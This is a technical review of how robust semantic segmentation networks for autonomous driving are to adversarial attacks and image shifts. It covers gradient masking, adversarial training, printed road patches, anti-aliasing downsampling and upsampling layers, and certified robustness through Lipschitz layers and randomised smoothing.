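Distance from the altered pixels offers no protection against attacks that change the whole image. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) compared eight architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes under such attacks. They limited the change to each colour value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and reported the share of its clean accuracy that each network kept. Every network lost at least 9% of its clean accuracy even when the limit was a quarter of one level, a change that rounding usually removes from a stored image.

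Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer, were more robust. FCN and DeepLab v2 both kept more of their accuracy with ResNet encoders, which have these connections, than with the older VGG encoders, which lack them. E-Net, which has residual connections and only 1.5 megabytes of parameters, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, which has 513 megabytes. Arnab and colleagues could not explain the effect. They also found that Dilated-Net's context module made it slightly less robust, although it improved accuracy on unperturbed images.

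The multi-scale version of DeepLab v2 was the most robust network in the study. It processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of full size and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. Convolutional networks respond differently to the same pattern at different sizes, so a perturbation designed for one scale tends to fail at another. In one test, a perturbation designed at half size did not reduce the full-size version's accuracy.

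That protection weakens when the attacker accounts for all the scales. With the perturbation limited to eight levels, the multi-scale network kept 53% of its accuracy against a simple one-step attack, compared with 38% for the full-size version. Against a stronger attack that refined the perturbation in repeated steps, the multi-scale network kept 21.5% and the full-size version 15.5%, so the lead shrank from 15 points to six.

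Processing the input had a similar effect. Arnab and colleagues randomly recompressed attacked images as JPEG files before the network labelled them, which raised mIoU from 15.5% to 47.7%. When they designed the attack to account for the compression, mIoU was 19.7%, so most of the apparent gain came from testing against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

### Gradient masking

The clearest false gain in robustness in the study by Arnab and colleagues came from the conditional random field (CRF), a component that encourages pixels with similar positions and colours to take the same label. CRF-RNN, which is an FCN with a CRF added as its last stage, kept noticeably more accuracy than the same FCN without the CRF when the attack aimed for any wrong label.

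Robustness rose with the network's confidence, which averaged 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it. Stronger smoothing did not make the network more robust, although one would expect it to because adversarial perturbations often resemble fine noise.

High confidence interferes with the attack itself. Most attacks compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's loss, and then move the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. For the standard loss, the slope with respect to the logit of the current label is:

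slope = p − 1

where p is the probability of that label. With logits of 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for person, p is 0.84 and the slope is −0.16. Now multiply every logit by ten. Road still has the highest score, and the label map stays the same for every possible image, attacked or not. But p is now so close to 1 that the slope is about −0.000000002, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. The attack loses its signal, although the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. This is gradient masking.

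Two further tests revealed gradient masking in CRF-RNN. Perturbations designed on the plain FCN worked better against CRF-RNN than those designed on CRF-RNN itself. This is a warning sign in any evaluation, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one with access only to a related network. When the attack aimed for the least likely class instead of any wrong one, the loss was large and its gradient strong again, and CRF-RNN was barely more robust than the FCN.

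A failed attack is weak evidence of safety because any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, which a better attack can lower.

### Stronger tests of robust networks

The main alternative to a robust architecture is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that solve:

minimise over θ: average over images of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

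Here x is an image, y its correct label map and δ the perturbation. Finding a good δ takes several steps. According to *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), adversarial training with k steps takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the test, as results for one published PSPNet show. The network was trained for Cityscapes with DDC-AT, a method in which half the training images are adversarial. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reported that, at a limit of eight levels, the network's mIoU was 24.4% against a ten-step attack and 13.0% against a 100-step attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) ran ten different attacks on every image, counted the most damaging result, and reported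 an mIoU of 0.01%. The earlier *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) had attributed the network's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

Gu and colleagues' method did no better. They reported 23.1% for their best PSPNet on Cityscapes after 100 attack steps. Its weights were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own versions with the published code, and the scores of these also dropped to almost zero. No single attack was the strongest in every case in the 2024 study, and some networks that withstood one attack failed against another.

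Training only on adversarial images provided some robustness but greatly reduced performance on clean images. A PSPNet trained this way on Cityscapes scored 20.3% under attack and 31.2% on clean images, compared with 66.3% on clean images after ordinary training.

Croce and colleagues got much better results on PASCAL VOC by starting from an encoder already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Their network paired a ConvNeXt encoder with UPerNet, a decoder that includes pyramid pooling. After the same short training, it scored 0.1% under attacks limited to four levels when it started from an ordinary encoder and 60.8% when it started from a robust one. Longer training gave 64.9% at four levels, 34.6% at eight and 5.5% at 12, with clean accuracy only about two points below that of ordinary training. The researchers warn that their evaluation relies on gradients and may overestimate the robustness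 of networks that mask their gradients, though they consider this unlikely after adversarial training.

Small objects remain the weak point, and the usual mIoU largely hides this. Halmosi and colleagues also computed mIoU for each image and averaged the results. One of the Croce networks scored 33% under attack by the usual measure but only 13% by the per-image average, down from 74% on clean images. In example images, the attack erases small birds from the segmentation completely while a large one partly survives, and the same pattern in a road scene would erase distant pedestrians first.

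### Architecture compared with adversarial training

The table separates the two kinds of change. All attacks are limited to eight levels. The first four rows come from Halmosi and colleagues and the last two from Croce and colleagues. The two groups used different attacks and image sizes, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Change | Held constant | Clean mIoU (%) | mIoU under attack (%) |
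|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training, robust encoder | UPerNet with ConvNeXt, PASCAL VOC | 72.5 to 72.1 | 0.0 to 32.8 |
| Ordinary to adversarial training, ordinary encoder | PSPNet, Cityscapes | 66.3 to 31.2 | 0.0 to 20.3 |
| PSPNet to DeepLabv3 | Ordinary training, Cityscapes | 66.3 to 67.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| PSPNet to DeepLabv3 | Adversarial training, Cityscapes | 31.2 to 33.3 | 20.3 to 20.7 |
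| PSPNet with ResNet-50 to UPerNet with ConvNeXt | Adversarial training, PASCAL VOC | 68.9 to 75.2 | 11.2 to 34.6 |
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt to Segmenter | Adversarial training, ADE20K | 31.7 to 28.7 | 4.9 to 5.3 |

Without adversarial training, the choice of architecture makes no difference against a strong attack on the whole image, because every network's score falls to zero. This agrees with *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, where strong perturbations defeated almost all of 76 networks. Arnab and colleagues measured differences between architectures that held for the attacks they used. However, with pixel changes limited to eight levels, those attacks took only ten steps, while Croce and colleagues used three attacks of 300 steps each.

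Architecture can greatly affect how robust a network is after adversarial training. ConvNeXt with UPerNet scored three times as high under attack as PSPNet with ResNet-50, but the two differed in encoder, decoder and robust starting point, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Attention seems to make little difference, since Segmenter, a transformer, scored about the same under attack as ConvNeXt with UPerNet.

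The results with robust encoders cover everyday photographs and varied scenes but not driving. For driving, the best evidence in these studies is still a network tested on Cityscapes that loses half its clean accuracy, and then a third of what remains when attacked.

### Printed patches on the road

An attacker outside the car can change the scene in front of the camera but can't edit the image itself. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that noise designed for one image stops working when the angle or the light changes. A patch can be conspicuous, but an attacker can print it and put it up beside a road.

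There is little evidence from physical tests, but it is fairly reassuring. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that Nesti and colleagues designed patches for billboards and tested them on Cityscapes images, in the CARLA driving simulator and in the real world. The patches lowered accuracy, but segmentation networks were harder to disrupt than classifiers and object detectors. Patches designed for varied viewing conditions worked better in the simulator and the real world, while simpler ones worked better on Cityscapes images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) adds that the effect on ICNet, a fast lightweight network, was much weaker in real scenes.

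Few others have studied this. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) noted the lack of research, and *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) still describes such research as scarce, citing only the work of Nesti and colleagues and a 2023 study by Rossolini and colleagues.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether one patch could affect both convolutional and transformer networks, including some whose parameters the attacker has never seen. They designed it using the convolutional PIDNet-S and the transformer SegFormer, and pasted it over 1.9% of each Cityscapes image. It lowered mIoU from 87.0% to 73.0% on PIDNet-S and from 74.3% to 67.8% on SegFormer. It also lowered mIoU by 7 to 15 points on four networks not used in the design. An earlier patch designed on PIDNet-S alone lowered mIoU by less than one point on each of those four, so keeping a car's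 network secret offers less protection than it seemed to.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. All four unseen networks were convolutional, and two were larger versions of PIDNet-S, so it is unclear whether the patch would transfer to an unseen transformer. Aggarwal and colleagues ran no physical tests and did not vary the weather or light. In their examples, the errors also cluster around the patch, whereas Nakka and Salzmann produced distant errors.

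### Limiting context as a safety measure

The distance results suggest a simple defence: shrink the receptive field so that a poster cannot affect the segmentation of a pedestrian across the road. The evidence for the FCN's stability at 100 pixels comes from one family of attacks with at most 100 steps, so a stronger attack might reduce that stability. But unlike the CRF's apparent benefit, it has a structural explanation, since little information travels that far through the network.

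Limiting the image context available to each prediction would lower clean mIoU by about seven points, judging by the gap between FCN and PSPNet on the same encoder. A strict limit would also rule out encoders with attention across the whole image, which are among the most accurate in fog, rain and darkness, and cars encounter those conditions far more often than adversarial billboards.

Limiting context defends only against disturbances at a distance from their target. When the disturbance could touch its target, the FCN still mislabelled 64% of the targeted pixels. Attackers can choose where to put a patch, for example on a bus shelter beside the people waiting there. The gap in the image between a patch and a pedestrian also shrinks as they get farther from the car, so distant pedestrians, who are already most affected by low resolution, would get the least protection. Limiting context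 can confine the damage from a patch, but its drawbacks outweigh this benefit as a general safety measure, and a guarantee would require a proven bound on the patch's effect.

A developer can also keep the context and check for signs of an attack. Nakka and Salzmann compared the features at each position with those typical of each class in training. For local attacks, the probability that an attacked image scored as more suspicious than a clean one was 0.87 to 1.00, depending on the network and the attack. The corresponding probability for individual mislabelled pixels was 0.82 to 0.98. Those attacks targeted only the labels, and Halmosi and colleagues caution that an attacker can often deceive a network and its detector together.

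## Downsampling and upsampling layers

Shifting an image by a single pixel can change some of a network's labels, even when no attacker has searched for a damaging pattern. This happens because of the layers that shrink the feature grid in the encoder and enlarge it again in the decoder. Researchers have borrowed replacements for these layers from signal processing, and most of them fit into an existing network without changing its overall design.

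### Aliasing

A layer that keeps every second value turns the pixel row 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, the same layer outputs 0, 0. The fine stripes become a uniformly bright or uniformly dark area, depending on the camera's position. In this effect, called aliasing, a pattern too fine for the new grid reappears as a coarser one. Averaging each value with its neighbour before downsampling gives 0.5 everywhere. This also removes the stripes, but the output stays the same when the row shifts.

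The sampling theorem states when a coarser grid can represent a signal without aliasing:

highest frequency < sampling rate / 2

Keeping every second value gives a sampling rate of one half per pixel, so the Nyquist limit is a quarter of a cycle per pixel. A pattern in the features must take more than four pixels to repeat to avoid aliasing, so the stripes, which repeat every two pixels, are aliased.

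Neither strided convolution nor max pooling ensures that features are smooth enough before downsampling them. A convolution with a stride of two is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second value. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem for max pooling with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one pixel the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Discarding values causes this change, since taking the maximum at every position would produce an output that shifts with the image. Each halving of resolution also doubles the shift needed before the features line up again. Leaving aside the image borders, an encoder with a total downsampling factor of 16 is guaranteed to reproduce its features only for shifts that are multiples of 16 pixels.

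Real encoders lose less information than this suggests, because they usually add channels as they shrink the grid. Chen, Gu and Fu (2024), in *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing*, point out that four filters can copy the four pixels of a 2×2 block into four separate channels, which preserves every value. They therefore estimate an equivalent sampling rate:

ESR = min(K, √(C_out / C_in)) / stride

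Here K is the filter width, and C_in and C_out are the numbers of channels before and after the layer. ResNet, ConvNeXt and the Swin transformer double their channels each time they halve the resolution, so their rate is about 0.71 instead of 0.5. A layer that preserves all the values can still produce unstable features. In the four-channel example, a one-pixel shift moves every value into a different channel, where the next layer applies different weights to it.

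### Repairs for downsampling

Zhang blurs the features just before the layer discards values. A typical filter replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. In the max-pooling example, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer together but still not equal. A strided convolution needs more computation, since the network has to compute the convolution at every position before blurring. Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet unchanged to save computation.

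With the widest of Zhang's filters, ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet image the same class 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter, and the error rate on artificially corrupted images fell from 60.6% to 58.1%. Zhang tested classification and image generation, but not segmentation.

A fixed filter blurs an object's outline as much as the noise beside it. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small convolution to predict a separate filter for each position and each group of channels. A softmax over the weights ensures that each filter can only average. The network learns to blur strongly where the features vary quickly and to leave smooth areas mostly alone. Predicting the filters increased ResNet-101's processing time for a small image from 4.3 to 6.4 milliseconds.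 Zou and colleagues tested the method on semantic segmentation, with results given below.

Small blur filters reduce aliasing without removing it entirely. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, remove it with a Fourier transform, which splits the feature map into waves of different frequencies. Their layer deletes every frequency too high for the smaller grid and transforms the rest back onto that grid. They tested it on image classifiers. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Accuracy under an attack limited to changes of one colour level rose from 7.2% to 10.0%.

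The Fourier layer had a much larger effect when combined with the least computationally demanding form of adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks. Networks trained this way often learn to resist one-step attacks but nothing stronger. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, an ordinary ResNet trained this way scored 0% at a limit of eight levels. The same network scored 0.1% with Zhang's blur and 36.7% with the Fourier layer.

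Cutting off frequencies abruptly creates ripples around sharp edges. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduce these ripples with a Hamming window, a weighting that gradually fades out the higher frequencies before the cut. Across four classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images was 0.2 to 3.2 points higher than with the ordinary networks. Most of that gain was present without the window, which added at most 0.6 points. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) applied both this layer and Zhang's blur to medical images, but for diagnosis rather than segmentation.

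Another approach preserves detail but changes how the layer chooses which values to keep. Keeping every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0 gives either 1, 1 or 0, 0. A rule that always keeps the set with the larger values selects 1, 1 wherever the row starts. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, learn such a rule from data and pair it with a matching upsampling layer. They report 100% shift consistency for segmentation on PASCAL VOC, 3.3 points above the baselines. Chaman and Dokmanić (2021), in *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling*, had earlier built a matching pair of layers for networks with a symmetric encoder and decoder, but tested it on reconstructing MRI and CT images. In a car, shift consistency would solve only part of the problem,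 because a moving camera also brings new content into view at the edges and changes the perspective.

### What anti-aliasing does for segmentation

To measure stability, Zou and colleagues take two random crops of the same image, segment each one and compute the share of pixels in the overlap that receive the same label. They average this share over all crops and images to get the mean average semantic segmentation consistency (mASSC). The table gives their results for DeepLabv3+, in per cent.

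| Downsampling | mIoU PASCAL VOC | mASSC PASCAL VOC | mIoU Cityscapes | mASSC Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5 | 95.5 | 78.5 | 96.0 |
| Fixed blur | 79.4 | 95.9 | 78.9 | 96.1 |
| Content-aware filters | 80.3 | 96.0 | 79.5 | 96.3 |

On Cityscapes, 4.0% of pixels changed label between crops, and the best filters lowered that to 3.7%. Repeated training runs differed by about 0.1 points, so the small improvement is probably real. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the pixels' surroundings, which differ between crops and also influence the labels, rather than from aliasing.

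Consistency is also a limited goal for safety, because mASSC compares two predictions with each other rather than with the ground truth. A network that labelled every pixel "road" would score 100%. If a network mistakes a fallen sofa for road in one crop, making it more stable will lead it to repeat the mistake in the other. Better sampling also adds no new way to represent uncertainty in the output, so unknown objects and confident errors remain problems.

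The amount of blur also matters. Chen and colleagues inserted blur filters of different sizes into UPerNet with a ResNet-50 encoder and tested the network on Cityscapes. Their aliasing score is the share of the features' spectral power above the frequency limit, and boundary IoU counts only pixels near object outlines. All figures are in per cent.

| Blur filter | mIoU | Boundary IoU | Aliasing score |
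|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 61.8 | 9.4 |
| 3×3 | 78.8 | 62.3 | 0.27 |
| 5×5 | 78.7 | 62.2 | 0.16 |
| 7×7 | 78.2 | 61.7 | 0.14 |

The smallest filter removed 97% of the measured aliasing and raised mIoU by 0.7 points. The largest filter removed slightly more aliasing but lost almost all of the mIoU gain because it also blurred the outlines.

Blurring before downsampling keeps thin objects from being deleted, but it makes them fainter. Suppose a pole is one position wide in the feature grid, so a row across it is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Without blurring, downsampling either keeps the pole at full strength or deletes it, depending on its position. Blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns the row into 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, and downsampling then leaves either a single ½ or two values of ¼. A wider filter makes the pole fainter still. In one of the example images from Zou and colleagues, the content-aware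 filters give a light pole a cleaner outline than either alternative. However, the scores in the two tables average over all classes, so they can't show whether results for poles and distant pedestrians improve or worsen overall.

Chen and colleagues also sorted boundary errors into three types: false outlines where there is no object, missing outlines that merge two regions, and outlines that are slightly misplaced. They consider the first two more important for driving and the third more important for surgery. They found that misplaced outlines are concentrated where aliasing is strong, while false and missing outlines tend to occur where it is fairly weak. Anti-aliasing therefore seems better suited to making outlines precise enough for surgery than to detecting pedestrians the network has missed.

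Aliasing also explains little of the damage from image noise. When Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, mIoU fell from 78.1% to 54.1%. The aliasing score rose only from 5.4% to 6.4% at the first of three downsampling steps, and it fell at the other two. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise makes aliasing worse, but a change of one point at one step is unlikely to account for a loss of 24 points in mIoU.

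*Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that aims to avoid the loss of detail altogether. It stretches the busy parts of a feature map before downsampling, so that their patterns repeat more slowly, and compresses the smooth parts to make room. The decoder later reverses the distortion. On ADE20K, the method raised mIoU by 1.5 points for Mask2Former with a small Swin encoder and by 1.4 points for a small InternImage network.

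The same study found that accuracy falls as aliasing rises in ResNet, Swin and ConvNeXt encoders. Aliasing may not cause the errors, since cluttered scenes contain more fine detail and are harder to label anyway. The method could also reduce the detail captured for small objects on the road if their kind was not labelled in training, because it learns to sample densely around the outlines of labelled objects and sparsely on smooth road.

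### Patch grids in transformers

Many vision transformers, including DINOv2, downsample the image in a single step by cutting it into square patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 colour values, and encoders of a common size turn it into 768 features. According to the formula for the equivalent sampling rate, this step need not lose any information. But the features still depend on where the patch boundaries fall, and a small shift of the image may put a pixel near an object's edge in a patch with different neighbours.

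Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, reduces the dependence on patch-grid position without retraining. The network processes the image four times, first with the patch grid in its normal place and then with it shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. The method aligns the four outputs and averages their logits. With a DINOv3 encoder, this raised mIoU on Cityscapes from 52.9% to 53.5%. Averaging four copies with ordinary pixel shifts gave 53.2%, so about half the gain comes from averaging alone. Using sixteen grid positions instead of four brought almost no further improvement.

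The benefit is larger near object boundaries. Ercan trained networks on scenes from the video game GTA5 and tested them on Cityscapes, scoring only pixels close to these boundaries. At a distance of five pixels, the score rose from 24.5 to 26.4 for DINOv2 and from 30.7 to 31.6 for DINOv3. However, the four passes took 88 milliseconds per image instead of 21, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 metres in the extra time. Averaging the patches before they enter the transformer would need only one pass, but it lowered mIoU from 51.9% to 44.5%.

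*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) computes the early features at every position, removes high frequencies with a Fourier transform before shrinking the grid, and uses a form of attention that preserves shifts. The final design isn't perfectly shift-invariant, because that would also have required a different activation function, which significantly reduced performance.

### Upsampling in the decoder

Decoders have to fill in values that the coarse grid doesn't contain. A transposed convolution multiplies a filter by each input value and adds the results to a larger output grid, where they can overlap. In one dimension, with a filter of size three and a stride of two, the first input value contributes to positions 0, 1 and 2, and the second to positions 2, 3 and 4. Away from the border, even positions therefore receive two contributions and odd positions one. If all inputs and weights are 1, the output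 alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions, this produces a grid pattern that was not in the input. Training can remove the pattern, since weights of ½, 1 and ½ give a uniform output, but the network may not learn such weights.

Interpolating between neighbouring values avoids the grid pattern but smooths away thin parts of objects. *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) shows this with PSPNet, which misses narrow projections on an aircraft's wing. The ideal interpolation filter in sampling theory is infinitely wide, so the paper proposes transposed convolutions with much larger filters, either 7×7 or 11×11. The 11×11 version also uses a parallel 3×3 filter for local detail.

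They tested the idea on PASCAL VOC in a U-Net (a network with a symmetric encoder and decoder) with a ConvNeXt encoder. The table shows mIoU in per cent, with attacks limited to eight colour levels. Nearest-neighbour upsampling repeats each value, and pixel shuffle fills the new positions with values from other channels.

| Upsampling | Clean | One-step attack | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
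| Transposed convolution, 2×2 | 78.45 | 47.33 | 14.43 | 5.54 |
| Pixel shuffle | 78.54 | 46.67 | 15.06 | 6.69 |
| Nearest neighbour | 78.40 | 46.08 | 15.34 | 7.65 |
| Transposed convolution, 11×11 with 3×3 | 79.33 | 51.25 | 18.15 | 7.08 |

The large filters improved accuracy by about one point on clean images and four under the one-step attack. Filters wider than 13×13 did not improve it further. Removing the parallel 3×3 filter slightly improved clean accuracy but made the network easier to attack.

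Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether the extra parameters explained the gain by enlarging the decoder's other convolutions to 7×7 while keeping 2×2 upsampling. Clean mIoU fell to 77.2%, and mIoU after 20 attack steps fell to 3.2%. The extra parameters alone therefore don't explain the gain, although the new blocks also differed from the old ones in other ways. Reducing uneven overlap can't fully explain it either, because the baseline's 2×2 filter, with the usual stride of two, writes to each output position exactly once. Smoother transitions between neighbouring output blocks, or the wider context, are more likely causes.

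Under the 20-step attack, every version scored below 8%, and upsampling by repeating values did slightly better than using the large filters. Adversarial training with one-step attacks barely helped, giving 20-step scores of 7.6% with 2×2 filters and 9.4% with the large ones. Both are far below the 34.6% that Croce and colleagues reached with a robust encoder on the same dataset and at the same attack limit, so changing the upsampling filters does not replace thorough adversarial training.

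## Layers with a bounded response to input changes

Attacks give only an upper limit on a network's robustness, whereas a certificate is a lower bound on its performance under every perturbation within a stated budget. One way to get a certificate is to build the network from layers whose output can't change more than their input does.

### From score gap to certified radius

A function f is L-Lipschitz if

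‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂

The bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. If L is 1, the change in the scores is never larger than the change in the image.

Suppose the two highest scores at a pixel differ by M. To change the label, the runner-up has to gain at least M on the leader. The shortest change that achieves this lowers the leader by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, and its length is √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. A perturbation of length ε moves the scores by at most L·ε, so no perturbation shorter than

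R = M / (L · √2)

can change the label. With logits of 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for person, M is 2. The certified radius R is then 1.41 if L is 1, but only 0.014 if L is 100. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the gap ten times larger, but it does the same to L, so the radius stays the same. The rescaling that can blind a gradient-based attack therefore gains nothing here.

A large gap is weak evidence of robustness when L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two image classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary ResNet has a gap of 10.2, but an input change of about 0.07 is enough to remove it. A classifier with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

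The certificate guarantees that small perturbations won't change a label, but the label can still be wrong. For example, if a network labels a fallen sofa as road by a wide margin, the certificate applies to that wrong label too.

### Orthogonal layers

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants. For a linear layer, including a convolution, the constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1. For 50 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the bound is over 600 million, which makes the resulting certificates worthless. The true constant may be far lower, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks.

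Limiting every layer to a constant of 1 solves this problem, but the layers can then shrink differences too much. If each layer shrinks differences by 10%, only 0.5% of a difference remains after 50 layers, and the gap between the scores shrinks with it. Orthogonal layers avoid both problems. Their weight matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so they can rotate or reflect a vector but never change its length.

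An ordinary training step would break this condition. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies. The first adds a penalty during training, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. The second, parameterisation, trains unconstrained numbers θ and computes the weights from them with a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), whose result is always orthogonal. Many such designs compute W once after training and then run as fast as an ordinary network. The third restricts the optimiser to orthogonal matrices, though Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolutional filters.

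Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, used parameterisation to build what they describe as the first efficiently trainable Lipschitz networks for this task. They also had to adapt the connections between layers, so the network divides the result by √N after concatenating N branches and by N after adding them. They replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features, with a layer that only centres them.

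Brau and colleagues based the network on DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabv3+, because it is accurate for a convolutional network and fast enough for real-time use. In their trials on photographs of pets, its mIoU averaged 3.3 points higher than FCN's and 1.9 points higher than U-Net's. They left out standard attention because it isn't Lipschitz. An attention layer multiplies values by weights that depend on products of features. The larger the features, the more a fixed change in the input can change the output, so no single Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs. Researchers have replaced those products with squared distances, which gives a finite constant, but the bound worsens as the number of positions grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

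This restriction is a serious drawback because it rules out DINOv2 and the other transformer encoders that hold up well in bad weather. It also rules out ordinary pretrained convolutional encoders, because their weights aren't orthogonal.

The constraint also lowers accuracy. Massena and colleagues trained the same architecture on Cityscapes with and without it. Pixel accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.1%, but mIoU fell from 64.6% to 51.8%, so the loss must be concentrated in classes that cover few pixels. The constrained network's score gaps were still too small for useful certificates, so they changed the training loss to favour larger gaps, which lowers clean accuracy further. The extra training time is less of an obstacle. With small images, the constrained network trained 2.4 times more slowly in batches of 30 but only 9% more slowly in batches of 100.

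### A bound for the whole image

A radius for each pixel assumes that an attacker spends the whole budget on that pixel. To change several labels at once, the attacker has to divide the budget among them. The scores of different pixels are separate entries in the network's output, so the squared lengths of their changes add up. An attacker with budget ε can therefore change a set of pixels only if

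Σ R(i)² ≤ ε², summed over the pixels i in the set

To find the largest such set, Massena and colleagues sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares until the budget runs out. Pixels that the network already labels wrongly count as having a radius of 0. Take an image of four pixels and a budget of 0.1, whose square is 0.01:

| Radius | Squared radius | Running total | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
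| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0089 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0489 | No |

Up to three of the four pixels may be wrong, so the certified pixel accuracy is 25%. From the same table, the budget needed to make all four wrong is at least √0.0489, or about 0.22.

Accounting for the shared budget matters more in larger images. If 100 correct pixels each have a radius of 0.05, a budget of 0.1 is enough to change any one of them, so checking them separately certifies none. But the budget can change at most four at once, so at least 96 stay correct, though the bound doesn't identify which ones.

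The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that an attacker can produce any score change of the permitted length. In tests on pet photographs, real attacks did less damage than the bound allowed, and the difference grew with the attack budget. Some of that difference may be due to weak attacks rather than a loose bound.

Since the correct labels aren't available on the road, the method can also use the network's own labels as the reference. It then bounds how many of those labels could change, whether or not they were correct.

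### Smoothing an ordinary network

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without special layers. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and gives each pixel its most frequent label. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so a label with a clear majority remains the most frequent. Brau and colleagues show that this guarantee is also a Lipschitz bound on a transformed version of the class probabilities, with a constant that depends only on the noise level.

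Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted the idea to segmentation in a method called SegCertify. It assigns a label only where one class has a probability above a threshold τ across the noisy copies, and abstains elsewhere. The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A σ of 0.25 and a τ of 0.75 give a radius of 0.17.

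The method estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, and the estimate can be wrong at any of the 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image. Fischer and colleagues limit the chance of one or more false certificates per image to 0.1%. The simplest correction divides this figure by the number of pixels, which allows each pixel an error chance of about 5 in 10 billion. They use a slightly more lenient procedure, but at least one pixel must still meet that threshold before any can be certified.

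Larger radii take much more computation because they require a higher threshold τ, which takes more copies to pass. If a pixel's true probability is only τ, all n copies agree with probability τⁿ. Passing the strict test takes 75 unanimous copies at τ = 0.75 and 419 at τ = 0.95. Fischer and colleagues used 100 copies for the lower threshold and 500 for the higher one.

The table shows their Cityscapes results for 100 images. One option they tested was to shrink the image, run the network on it, and enlarge the result.

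| Network and image size | Radius | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Abstained (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full size | None | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trained with noise, full size | None | 91 | 57 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.34 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.34 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
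| SegCertify, quarter size | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

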